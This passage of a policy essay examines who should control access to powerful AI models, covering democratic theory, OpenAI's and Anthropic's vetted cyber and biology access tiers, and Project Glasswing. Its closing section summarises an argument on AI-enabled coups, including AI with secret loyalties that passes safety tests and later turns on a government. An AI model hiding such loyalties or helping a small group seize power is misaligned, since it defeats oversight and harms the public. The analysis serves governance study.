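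The third premise is the weak one, but according to *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), many democrats reject one of the first two instead, for example by treating political questions as matters of taste. That is hard to maintain for access to AI, because somebody who can tell a serious flaw from a false alarm knows things about the danger of a model that most voters don't. *Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff 2016) adds that people who deny political expertise altogether can't easily explain how they criticise politicians or choose between candidates.

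Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, describes three juries. One ignores the evidence, one convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and one convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that nobody should have to submit to such a verdict, even if it happens to be correct. He infers a competence principle: it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, if the body making the decision is incompetent or morally unreasonable, or decides in an incompetent or unreasonable way.

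Voters choose governments, which also impose momentous decisions on people who cannot walk away. Brennan therefore thinks citizens have a right to competent voters, and suggests an exam for voters, similar to a driving test. Brennan's principle disqualifies the incompetent but does not imply that experts should be in charge. A later wording of the principle, which Munn quotes, also requires decision-makers to act in good faith.

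If the competence principle is sound, it applies to every gatekeeper that can call on the force of the state. A minister who barred a laboratory out of ignorance would violate it just as a careless electorate would. A developer that turns away a customer uses no force, so the principle does not strictly apply. But Brennan defends the principle on the grounds that nobody should expose others to undue risk through careless decisions, and that reasoning also applies to a company's choice to release a dangerous model.

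### Replies to the argument from expertise

Estlund accepts that some people know better than others but denies that this gives them a right to be in charge. A nutritionist may know which diet would do you good but has no right to force you to follow it. A surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund calls inferring a right to power from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". He holds that a justification for power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, which excludes those of people who think, for example, that their race should rule others.

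The economist Bryan Caplan, unpersuaded by Estlund, replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" sounds like a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that defending democracy by appeal to general acceptability was close to circular. Estlund does not base his case on the majority's size, but Caplan's suspicion has some force because much depends on whose objections count as reasonable. Viehoff notes that other critics doubt whether anyone can draw a principled line between reasonable and unreasonable objections.

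Brennan's version avoids the expert/boss fallacy, but it still needs a test of competence, and reasonable people disagree about where to set the pass mark. Estlund adds that the people who pass might share hidden biases that outweigh their knowledge. Brennan concedes that a restricted electorate may therefore be unjust, but defends it as less unjust than letting everyone vote. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues that restricting the vote can't guarantee a competent result either. It proposes keeping universal suffrage and asking political parties to offer only sound options, so that voters need less knowledge to choose well. A legislature could similarly have specialists discard unworkable proposals for access rules before it chooses among the rest.

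Viehoff's own objection is that even if experts exist, it is unclear how anyone would recognise them. Following an expert helps me only if I can pick out the right expert more reliably than I can answer the question myself. I can't make shoes, but I can tell whether a shoemaker's shoes fit. With moral questions I have no such independent check, because I can judge someone's moral record only by my own moral views. People with different values will therefore trust different experts, and no single expert will have authority over them all.

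Only some expertise about AI access can be tested against results. Anyone can eventually check whether the flaws a security researcher reported were real, but there is no comparable test of whether that researcher struck the right balance between access for hospitals and access for independent programmers. People also disagree about technical matters, as they did over the rival counts of Project Glasswing's repairs.

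Experts also have interests of their own. Anthropic, for example, controls access to a model that it also sells. Seger and colleagues cite the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which followed cost-cutting decisions at BP, a company with many engineers. They think competition could push AI developers into similar mistakes. In an exchange on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund wrote that, given the history, citizens could reasonably doubt the benefits of rule by college graduates or economists. In Harrison (2024), *Why the Experts Should Answer to the Amateurs*, the political economist Jonathan Bendor argues that experts should be accountable to non-experts because they are themselves amateurs at most things outside their speciality.

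All of these replies allow the public to rely on experts. Viehoff distinguishes between obeying people because they are experts and appointing experts to an office whose authority comes from something other than their expertise. A chief safety inspector may be hired for an engineering degree, but factories must obey the inspector because the law gives the office that power, and they would have to obey a less able successor too.

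### Choosing the destination and flying the plane

Many people would have the public choose the ends and experts choose the means. A well-known *New Yorker* cartoon mocks populism by showing an airline passenger asking the others to let him fly the plane. Interfluidity (2024) agrees that passengers should not fly the plane, but adds that the pilot must take them where they contracted to go. By law, a public authority decides what a pilot must know to get a licence, rather than the pilot or the passengers on a given flight.

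The division works well when people can state the end clearly, agree on it and check whether they have reached it. In Viehoff's example, citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of disease, and they may have good reason to obey the government's chief scientist if that is the best way to do it. Something similar could work for AI. A legislature might decide that only people who defend computer systems may use a model with reduced refusals for hacking. Specialists could then work out how to verify an applicant's job and whether their office is secure enough. Few voters would want to settle those details, and voters would lose little by leaving them to others.

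Letting citizens choose the aims of policy works less well when they can't tell whether those aims were met. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2017) makes this objection to the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who wants citizens to choose society's aims. A yacht owner who knows nothing about sailing can at least see whether the captain has reached Bermuda or Haiti, but voters who lack the social science to choose between policies will also struggle to tell whether politicians pursued their aims faithfully. Restricting access to AI raises the same difficulty. If a year passes without a catastrophic attack, the restriction may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent.

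The division also assumes that officials only carry out the wishes of others. Landa and Pevnick (2019) doubt this even of elected representatives, who in their account actually rule. They see this as a strength of representative democracy, which they think can offer the benefits of expert rule without the usual objections to it. If they are right, an access agency would inevitably make some political choices, and the public would need to do more than state its aims to control the agency.

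The most serious difficulty is deciding how much risk is acceptable. Suppose specialists estimate that giving 1,000 independent researchers a powerful hacking model would prevent 20 ordinary break-ins a year, but would also raise the yearly chance of an attack that shuts hospitals across the country from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If such an attack is as bad as 10,000 ordinary break-ins, the extra risk is equivalent to 10 break-ins a year, and the researchers should get access. If it is as bad as more than 20,000, the extra risk outweighs the benefit, and they should not. Computer scientists can't determine how many break-ins such an attack is equivalent to, because that depends on how much people care about rare disasters compared with frequent smaller losses. Seger and colleagues count acceptable risk thresholds among the "hard normative questions" on which cultures and values differ.

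The estimates also involve judgements of value. The chance of disaster might be anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and an adviser who reports the highest figure has decided that underestimating the risk would be worse than overestimating it. The public also needs advice to set a sensible threshold, because the weight it gives to a hospital shutdown should depend on how long the shutdown would last and how many patients would die. Specialists need to give the range and explain the basis for it, and someone the public has authorised needs to choose the threshold and review it when the estimates change.

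A plane also differs from an AI system in who bears the risk. Passengers accept the risk when they buy a ticket. Hospital patients whose records a criminal steals with an AI model never agreed to it, and are more like people living under the flight path. They have no say in a contract between a developer and its customers, which is a reason for public law to set some of the terms.

Interfluidity would let a plane's passengers vote if a catastrophe forced it to divert to a place with no onward flights. That seems right if there is time, but a vote would take too long if the plane were running out of fuel. An access regime faces the same constraint when a dangerous flaw leaks, as the PHP flaws did in October 2026. The public can still decide beforehand who may act in an emergency, for how long, and who they must answer to afterwards.

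### Five conditions for a legitimate gatekeeper

These arguments support five conditions, which can apply to a company, a government department or a licensing body:

1. An accountable body gave the gatekeeper its authority before the gatekeeper used it.
2. The gatekeeper publishes its criteria.
3. It gives reasons for its decisions.
4. People whom a decision affects can appeal.
5. The public can change the rule or remove the decider.

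Lazar argues that the right to govern must be granted in advance through democratic authorisation, which resembles consent and, like consent, has to be public. Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables by lottery and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper, you can't know whether you must obey, so the appointment has failed. Abiri reaches a similar condition by looking at which institutions a community already accepts, and wants those institutions to make the rules for AI. Philosophers who think that using power wisely is enough to justify it would reject the condition, and so would a developer that sees its model simply as private property. A strict version would also have counted against Project Glasswing, because no legislature had set up a body to choose the members. A milder version would let a developer act first in an emergency and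 seek approval within a fixed period.

Both Lazar and Abiri support published criteria, because people need to know what a rule says to follow it or to notice that an official has bent it. Security officials may object that publishing criteria tells dishonest applicants what to fake. That is a good reason to keep secret how a gatekeeper detects forged documents, but a much weaker reason to hide what kinds of organisation may apply or which models the rules cover.

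Lazar argues that gatekeepers must give reasons because the public needs to know whether they are acting within their authority. They owe an explanation to the whole political community, including people who never applied for access, and a reasonably competent citizen should be able to understand it. They need not explain every decision separately if they can explain how the system works. Abiri suggests short letters in plain language when a decision has serious consequences for someone. Anyone who thinks a private seller may choose its customers freely would reject a duty to give reasons, and an intelligence agency would want exceptions for reasons that would reveal its sources.

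Brennan supports appeals, holding that nobody should have to submit to an incompetent decision merely because the same body usually decides well. Abiri wants an impartial reviewer with published deadlines and the power to correct the rule as well as the result, but warns that appeals can't give a decision-maker authority it lacks. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasons. The board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but its reviews can't justify Meta's having that power. Defenders of quick restrictions may object that appeals cause delay. This matters when a head start lasts only a few months, since an appeal that took as long would be worthless to the applicant.

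Lazar requires that the public be able to replace those in power, directly or through representatives. Seger and colleagues support public control because they think no single company should decide which risks everyone else must accept. Brennan would object to giving that control to an incompetent electorate, and Masley would want limits on what a majority may impose on a minority. Lazar's condition also leaves open who counts as the public. It creates a problem for developers that publish their weights, because voters who later change their minds cannot recall the copies. Someone who shares Howard's distrust of gatekeepers would reply that with open weights, there is at least no gatekeeper to remove.

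## How trusted-operator programmes work

A gatekeeper seldom knows the people and organisations that apply to become trusted operators, so it vets their identity, purpose and security by checking documents, asking for commitments and monitoring them after approval. OpenAI and Anthropic both run vetting programmes for cybersecurity and biology. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described the two companies as a new centre of power in the security industry, where firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure.

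### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. It has a lower tier, Blue, and a higher tier, Red. A freelance security tester who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and secure the account before doing anything else. OpenAI requires a hardware security key, a small physical device used to sign in. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. A thief who steals the tester's password can't reach the model without the key.

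The tester can then start the identity check. If it fails, OpenAI may offer another attempt, but its support staff cannot overturn the result or give details of the checks behind it. A gatekeeper that owes people reasons for its decisions would have to disclose more. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI cannot approve any applicants there.

Organisations and governments apply separately. Any employee can start a company's application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask what the organisation does, how capable its security team is and what defensive work it plans. It then weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security industry. The last criterion probably favours firms whose work protects many customers. Buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee approval.

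Approval alone does not reduce refusals. In a company, an owner must first choose which employees or projects get access. The user must then switch Daybreak on for each request that needs it, because it is off by default. An approved user writing an ordinary program therefore works under the same safeguards as everyone else.

Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access, build it into a product or pass it on to customers. This ban is essential because OpenAI has vetted the company but not its customers. Without it, a single approved reseller could open the model to thousands of unvetted people.

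Even after a user is approved, OpenAI's filters may block or slow a request, or send it to another model, and the model itself may decline to help. Users who think a block is mistaken can ask OpenAI to review it.

Users can also lose access without misusing it. An individual who no longer has a qualifying hardware key on their account can lose approval, and must then repeat the identity check and wait for a new review. OpenAI has removed some Blue users because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

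### What Blue and Red open

The two tiers cover different models and are meant for different work. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws and responding to break-ins. Red is for advanced security assessments, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. The table shows the tiers as of late November 2026.

| Models | Without approval | Blue | Red |
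|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and supported earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except for Blue users inside a Red-approved organisation | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
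| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue users can use OpenAI's newest general models, but they face the same refusals there as the public. To get fewer refusals, they have to use an older or smaller model. OpenAI has said it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users.

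Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. OpenAI says only that Red is for approved businesses, but the likely reason is that the extra controls depend on an organisation behind the user. For GPT-6 Cyber, for example, an organisation must register the network addresses from which it will send requests, and an owner must enable the project. Unlike a researcher working alone, a company employee also has managers who may notice misuse and can dismiss the person responsible.

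### One task at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows what reduced refusals mean in practice. At that time there were three levels of access: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a special version that OpenAI was offering to a limited group of critical infrastructure defenders.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a flaw that is already public. Defenders need such demonstrations to check that a repair works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, and may offer safer help such as a tool for detecting affected versions of the software. With Trusted Access, the model writes the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

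The user then asks to run the attack against a live system. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and suggests ways to check the user's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for attacking the live target and successfully tests it on the practice server.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much better at hacking. The second request in the example contains no evidence that the user has permission to attack the target, so the case for answering it depends almost entirely on checks OpenAI made before the conversation began. An approved user who lied about having permission could send the same request. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in May, when it wrote that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

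### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026, Anthropic's programme had a single level of access and did not include the Mythos models. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval letter from September, limited the grant to one account and the uses the applicant had described. Under this grant, Anthropic stopped blocking basic penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, but continued to block ransomware and large-scale data theft. It reserved the right to narrow or revoke the grant if the applicant's work went beyond the approved uses.

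Anthropic now has three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported flaws are real. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers penetration testing and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
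- **Specialized Access** covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks, again with permission. Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government, allows up to 25 users and sets no target date.

All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model for security work. An individual with Defense Access can use it only for defensive tasks, while an individual with OpenAI's Blue tier gets reduced refusals only on models other than the newest. Anthropic relies more than OpenAI on restricting tasks rather than models. This gives individuals more access, but it depends more on software that can distinguish checking a flaw from exploiting it.

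Anthropic enforces some conditions automatically. If a company using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit on Red Team users, for instance, all of its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra people. Anthropic may also review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, and Anthropic advises them to bring stronger evidence.

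Like OpenAI, Anthropic restricts approved organisations to internal work by default. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a second approval for each service. The firm's own staff must operate the model. Clients may receive a finished report but may not write instructions for the model or see its raw output. Anthropic explains that the riskiest behaviour happens when users have direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model. It does not yet accept applications for products that would give clients direct access.

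### Access for biologists

Biologists had to wait longer for Anthropic's best models. In August, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its less capable Opus models. It introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program with Mythos 5.1 and worked with the US government to enrol the first participants. At first, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By late November, after the release of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply.

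The wait put researchers at a real disadvantage. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a test in which Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 biological targets, a first step in developing many drugs. Outside laboratories found that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. Fable 5.1 passed protein-design questions to an Opus model.

Anthropic adjusts the safeguards for each field separately, so a security team in the highest cyber tier still faces the normal safeguards for biology. This limits the damage if Anthropic has misjudged the team or someone steals its account.

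OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of models for biology. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for business customers in the United States. Early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. In September, OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide.

The entry conditions differ from those for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Request access*, the form for the original preview, requires legitimate research with clear public benefit, such as improving health or strengthening defences against biological weapons. The organisation must also have a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person responsible for safety. The applicant must show government identification and provide basic information about the business.

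A security team can meet its conditions by showing that it protects its own systems, but "clear public benefit" is easier to dispute. People may disagree about whether a cosmetic treatment qualifies, or a drug that few patients could afford. When OpenAI judges such cases, it partly directs how the model is used, because it decides which kinds of research deserve its best biological model as well as which laboratories are safe.

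By November GPT-Rosalind also had two tiers, Discovery and Research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. It uses an older model, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly. Research covers frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. A laboratory with Discovery needs a further review to move to Research.

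University laboratories in the United States can apply through the scientist who leads them. Laboratories elsewhere need a business agreement with OpenAI, and biologists without an institution cannot apply. Applicants to another OpenAI life-science programme must go through their account representative. Its members get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block help with weapons.

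### How Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing

All of these programmes rely on applications, although Project Glasswing, through which partners have found thousands of flaws, began with a list that Anthropic drew up. The launch partners Anthropic named in April included the chipmakers Broadcom and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Three other launch partners, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, also offer Claude to customers through their cloud services.

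In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The new organisations are in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* says they were invited and include power, water and telecommunications companies and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access to the model.

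Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This makes sense if the purpose is to give defenders a head start, because repairing one widely used program protects everyone who runs it. But it puts smaller suppliers at a disadvantage. If a company's software runs the pharmacies of a country of five million people, an attack on it could never affect 100 million, but a failure would be just as serious for the patients there.

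Choosing members from personal knowledge also could not scale far enough. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need advanced cyber tools, and two hundred members is at most 0.1% of that number. To select members by the hundreds of thousands, a developer needs forms, published criteria and quick reviews.

The early choices still matter because Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access without requiring new approval for current models. Newcomers to that tier must go through the full review.

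### Tiers for AI systems

In September 2026, Toh and Jain proposed that independent bodies set the conditions of access. They define tiers of access by the system instead of the applicant. The first tier, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone may use anonymously. The second is for exploration, including research and business development, with identity checks that become stricter as the models become more capable. The third contains the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use, with records of who did what.

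A regulator would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, autonomy, field of use, declared purpose and safety record. If these factors pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply, so a developer could not put a powerful model in the first tier by calling it educational.

This would restrict access much more than the companies do. On a strict reading, Toh and Jain would put Claude Fable, which Anthropic sells to everyone, in the third tier because of its underlying ability. Under their proposal, good safeguards can widen access within a tier but cannot move a system to a lower one. A student who now pays for Fable to help with programming would need to get access through a vetted organisation. That is a serious drawback if the safeguards work, although the restriction would offer better protection if somebody found a way round them.

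### What developers check and what they leave unchecked

The programmes collect a good deal of evidence, but it answers some questions about an applicant much better than others.

| Question about the applicant | What the developer relies on |
|---|---|
| Who is it? | Identity documents, sometimes a live photograph, and business registration |
| Is the account secure? | Technical controls, and the applicant's own declarations |
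| Does it have permission to test the system? | Mainly the applicant's word |
| Is it skilled? | Little at the lower tiers; certificates, published work or test reports for Anthropic's Red Team Access |
| Does it have good judgement? | No direct test |
| How will it behave in future? | Monitoring and the threat of withdrawal |

Identity is the easiest to establish. A criminal can still borrow or buy somebody's identity, but this costs money and leaves a trail. Developers can check some security measures themselves but must trust users about the rest. OpenAI can detect whether an individual has registered a suitable hardware key, and Anthropic can refuse old login credentials. But Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they run background checks on staff and control their devices.

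Permission is harder to verify because it changes with every job. A testing firm may be hired to test one hospital this week and another next week. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams, which imitate attackers, to confirm that someone with authority over the system being tested approves each test in advance. Neither company describes a routine check of this permission before the model answers.

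The two tiers open to individuals require little evidence of skill. OpenAI asks organisations about their security capabilities, and Anthropic sets more specific requirements for Red Team Access. An in-house team can submit recognised certificates, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs at least two certified testers, along with other evidence. But one approval can cover up to 75 people on the named team, and Anthropic does not require a certificate from each of them.

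A certificate can show that someone knows how to break into a computer, but not that they will stop when a live system begins to fail, or refuse an employer who wants to look at a competitor's network. The companies have no test for this kind of judgement and rely on each employer to supervise its staff.

Monitoring has to deal with whatever vetting missed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains why this is difficult. Proposals for customer checks at cloud companies usually concern large, identifiable customers who rent computers for long training jobs. Requests to a finished model, by contrast, are small, numerous and often generated by other programs. A developer can check an account once and have software watch its requests, but no person could read them all.

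Monitoring also covers only what happens on the developer's service. An approved user can ask for an exploit for a legitimate test, save it and use it months later against somebody else. Anthropic lets some organisations that are already exempt from its data retention rules keep that exemption, so it has no month-long record of their conversations to search if it later suspects one of them.

### Three applicants

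A power utility with a small security team should find it fairly easy to get basic access. It would give Anthropic its legal name, address and registration number, verify the applicant's identity, describe its work and confirm its account security. Defense Access would then let the team investigate break-ins and check flaws in the software the utility runs. From 15 December, the utility would also have to use sign-in methods that resist phishing and stop using long-lived access keys.

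Testing the grid's control systems by attacking them would be much harder. Anthropic gives power grids as an example of what Specialized Access is for, but states that operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation. The utility would have to show what its staff are authorised to test and what Red Team Access prevents them from doing. If it hires outside testers instead, the testing firm has to apply and needs the extra approval for client work. People who depend on the grid might then have to wait for the test while the firm's application is under review.

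An independent researcher can get Defense Access or Blue with a paid plan and proof of identity, though OpenAI also requires a hardware key. Anthropic's offer is better for someone who wants the strongest model. Neither company has an ordinary route for an independent researcher who needs to develop attacks, whatever their record. A one-person company would not help much with Anthropic unless it had an accreditation or similar proof. Without that, it would need to be at least a year old and employ a second certified tester. A mediocre tester at an approved firm can therefore get tools that an outstanding one working alone cannot. The rule makes sense if supervision matters more than talent, but it excludes some of the people most likely to find important flaws.

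The security agency of a small state has the most difficult case. OpenAI has a separate application for governments, and Anthropic accepts government red teams that can name their leader, confirm that their tests are authorised and show evidence of their work. But Anthropic also considers the law where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

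These are reasonable concerns, and a state agency can do little to remove them. Unlike a private firm, it can hardly promise to resist its own government's orders. In many countries the people who protect public networks also work closely with the intelligence services, or belong to one. The same team may want to find a flaw both to repair its own country's tax system and to help colleagues break into somebody else's. Identity documents would not distinguish the two purposes, since every member of the team might be who they say they are.

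To get Specialized Access, the agency would also have to explain to an American company, in a review involving the US government, which critical systems it needs to attack and what it cannot yet test. Its conversations with the model would then be stored for a month by default. A close ally might accept this, but another state might prefer a less capable open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it can run without anyone's permission.

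## The case for and against letting developers choose

Every bank, hospital and government agency that wants Claude Mythos has to convince a private company to provide it. Defenders of this arrangement argue that a seller may refuse a customer, that the company that built a model knows best what it can do, and that a company can act within days, whereas a legislature needs months or years. They add that when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, no law assigned the decision to anybody else. If these claims are all true, they support letting developers choose, at least until a public authority is ready to take over.

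### The right to refuse a customer

American law generally lets businesses choose their customers. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a manufacturer's right to decide whom it deals with, as long as it is not trying to create or keep a monopoly. But a restaurant may not turn people away because of their race or religion, and railways have to serve anyone who pays the usual charge. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Court ruled against an electricity company that had refused to supply towns wanting to run their own local networks.

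Otter Tail's refusal mattered because the towns had no other practical source of power. In April 2026, a company that wanted the hacking ability of Mythos Preview was in a similar position. By December it could also apply to OpenAI, so a refusal from one developer did less damage. But a second developer helps only if its rules differ from the first one's, and both developers normally exclude independent researchers who need to develop attacks.

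The right to refuse a customer also does little to establish a developer's duties to people outside the sale, such as the patients of a hospital whose software supplier Anthropic turns down. A seller normally has no duty to protect strangers from criminals, but an AI developer's position is different because its work may help attackers gain the same abilities as its systems sooner.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that Mythos was about on trend for a model of its size and computing power. A competitor would therefore probably have built something similar before long, so Anthropic may not have brought the danger forward by much. That reduces Anthropic's responsibility for the danger, but the supplier still needs the model, and Anthropic still decides whether to provide it.

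### Knowledge, speed and the missing law

Developers know their models best. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that most researchers able to evaluate the strongest systems work for the companies building them. Ball writes that the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary took Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview seriously enough to call bank leaders to an urgent meeting.

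But choosing among applicants also requires knowledge about the applicants, and an AI company has no special insight into which supplier keeps a country's ambulances running or whether a foreign security agency is independent of its police. Developers are also partly responsible for how little outsiders know about their models. Hatheway notes that research organisations without a relationship with a developer often can't get full access to its models.

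The claim about speed is only partly right. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its first users on the same day, and a month later the White House was still considering a working group on government review. In June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) criticises the government for routinely relying on laws written for other purposes. The suspension shows that a government can stop a release quickly, but the US government had no comparable tool for deciding which hospitals or banks should get a model first.

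The fourth claim, that no law determined who could use the model, was true in April. Anthropic could have released the model to everyone, kept it secret or drawn up a list of users, and each would have been a private decision affecting the public. Critics who object to the list need to explain which alternative would have been better. Anthropic might have asked a public body to choose, but the obvious American candidate, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated models under voluntary agreements with developers and did not select users.

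This defence weakens the longer a company keeps making the decision alone. A company that acts alone in an emergency can still ask for a law, or offer to hand the decision over by a certain date. Ball opposes giving the decision to a single licensing body, because the risks of AI are too varied for one agency and both the industry and its opponents would put pressure on it. He also thinks licensing would concentrate too much power, and would rather have private organisations verify developers' safety claims. But the power to choose users is already concentrated in a few companies, and verifying that a model is safe does not settle who should have access to it.

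### Lobbying and commercial interests

Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security vendors, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure were trying to use the most advanced models in their work.

Organisations can be expected to lobby for access when there is no formal way to apply. A large bank can call somebody it already does business with, while a small town's water company may not know whom to ask. Anthropic has not published a list of the organisations it turned down, so outsiders can't tell whether persistence helped. It has since opened application programmes with published criteria, which answer part of this objection but came too late for anyone who needed the model in April.

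Anthropic also had business ties to many of the companies it chose. Five of the 11 launch partners of Project Glasswing were shareholders by the end of the year. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the price of Anthropic's November share offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom bought shares in a private sale alongside the offering.

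The same five companies make or run much of the world's software and hardware, and a disinterested committee would probably have picked most of them too, so their selection doesn't prove favouritism. The harder cases are companies that a committee might have picked and Anthropic did not. For example, some security vendors compete with the code scanner that Anthropic sells. If Anthropic refused one of them access, the vendor couldn't find out whether the reason was safety or competition.

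Axios observed that selective access lets developers earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals. A developer that withheld its model from everyone would earn nothing from it, so it has a financial reason to judge enough customers trustworthy.

### Whose defenders come first

Applying even a simple rule that sounds neutral, such as giving credible defenders access first, draws a developer into politics. An American company will naturally think of the firms that run the systems its own customers use. For people in a smaller country, the most credible defender may be their government's cybersecurity agency, and the developer then has to decide whether to trust that government.

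Deciding whether to grant access is much harder for a developer with some governments. Two factions may both claim to rule a country. An elected government may have begun jailing its opponents, and the people who protect its networks may also help it watch those opponents. Refusing that government leaves its citizens' medical records exposed, but agreeing may strengthen leaders who intend never to leave office. The developer would also need a policy for when a powerful autocracy demands the access its small democratic neighbour has just received.

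A developer could avoid some of these cases by admitting only private security firms. But many such firms work for governments, and public hospitals and tax offices need protection too. Choosing whose systems to protect first is a political decision even when everyone given access is honest.

Anthropic now works with the US government to review applicants for its highest tier. Officials have more experience of judging foreign states than an AI company does, but they are likely to judge them by American interests. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues that elected leaders should make some choices, including how much risk to accept, but should not manage the process in detail.

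### The users nobody vets

A developer's own staff can use its models without applying to an outside gatekeeper. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, companies use the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini internally for months before releasing them. Much of this use is necessary. For instance, employees have to test a model for dangerous abilities, and they can't measure those abilities if it keeps refusing.

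The internal version can therefore be more powerful in practice than anything customers get. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on the governance of internal use, points out that the internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the public one. The company can also use the model for especially valuable work, such as automating its own AI research. If that succeeds, the next model arrives sooner, and employees again get it first.

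In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this kind of exclusive access could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Anyone who wants to seize a country needs many other people to cooperate, above all soldiers and officials.
2. Those people can refuse, which protects everyone else.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work instead.
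4. A few people might control such AI while nobody else has anything comparable.
5. They could then take power without broad support.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways people could use future AI systems that outperform humans in most kinds of work to stage a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that is openly loyal to them. The leaders of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their safety tests and later turn on the government. Or a few insiders with sole access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking could use them to gain power gradually until a coup was possible.

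The third step is furthest from present experience. A model that can break into a ministry's computers still can't occupy the building. Soldiers' refusal to follow orders would also matter until an army had handed over a great deal to machines. Hacking and persuasion could weaken a government well before armies reached that point.

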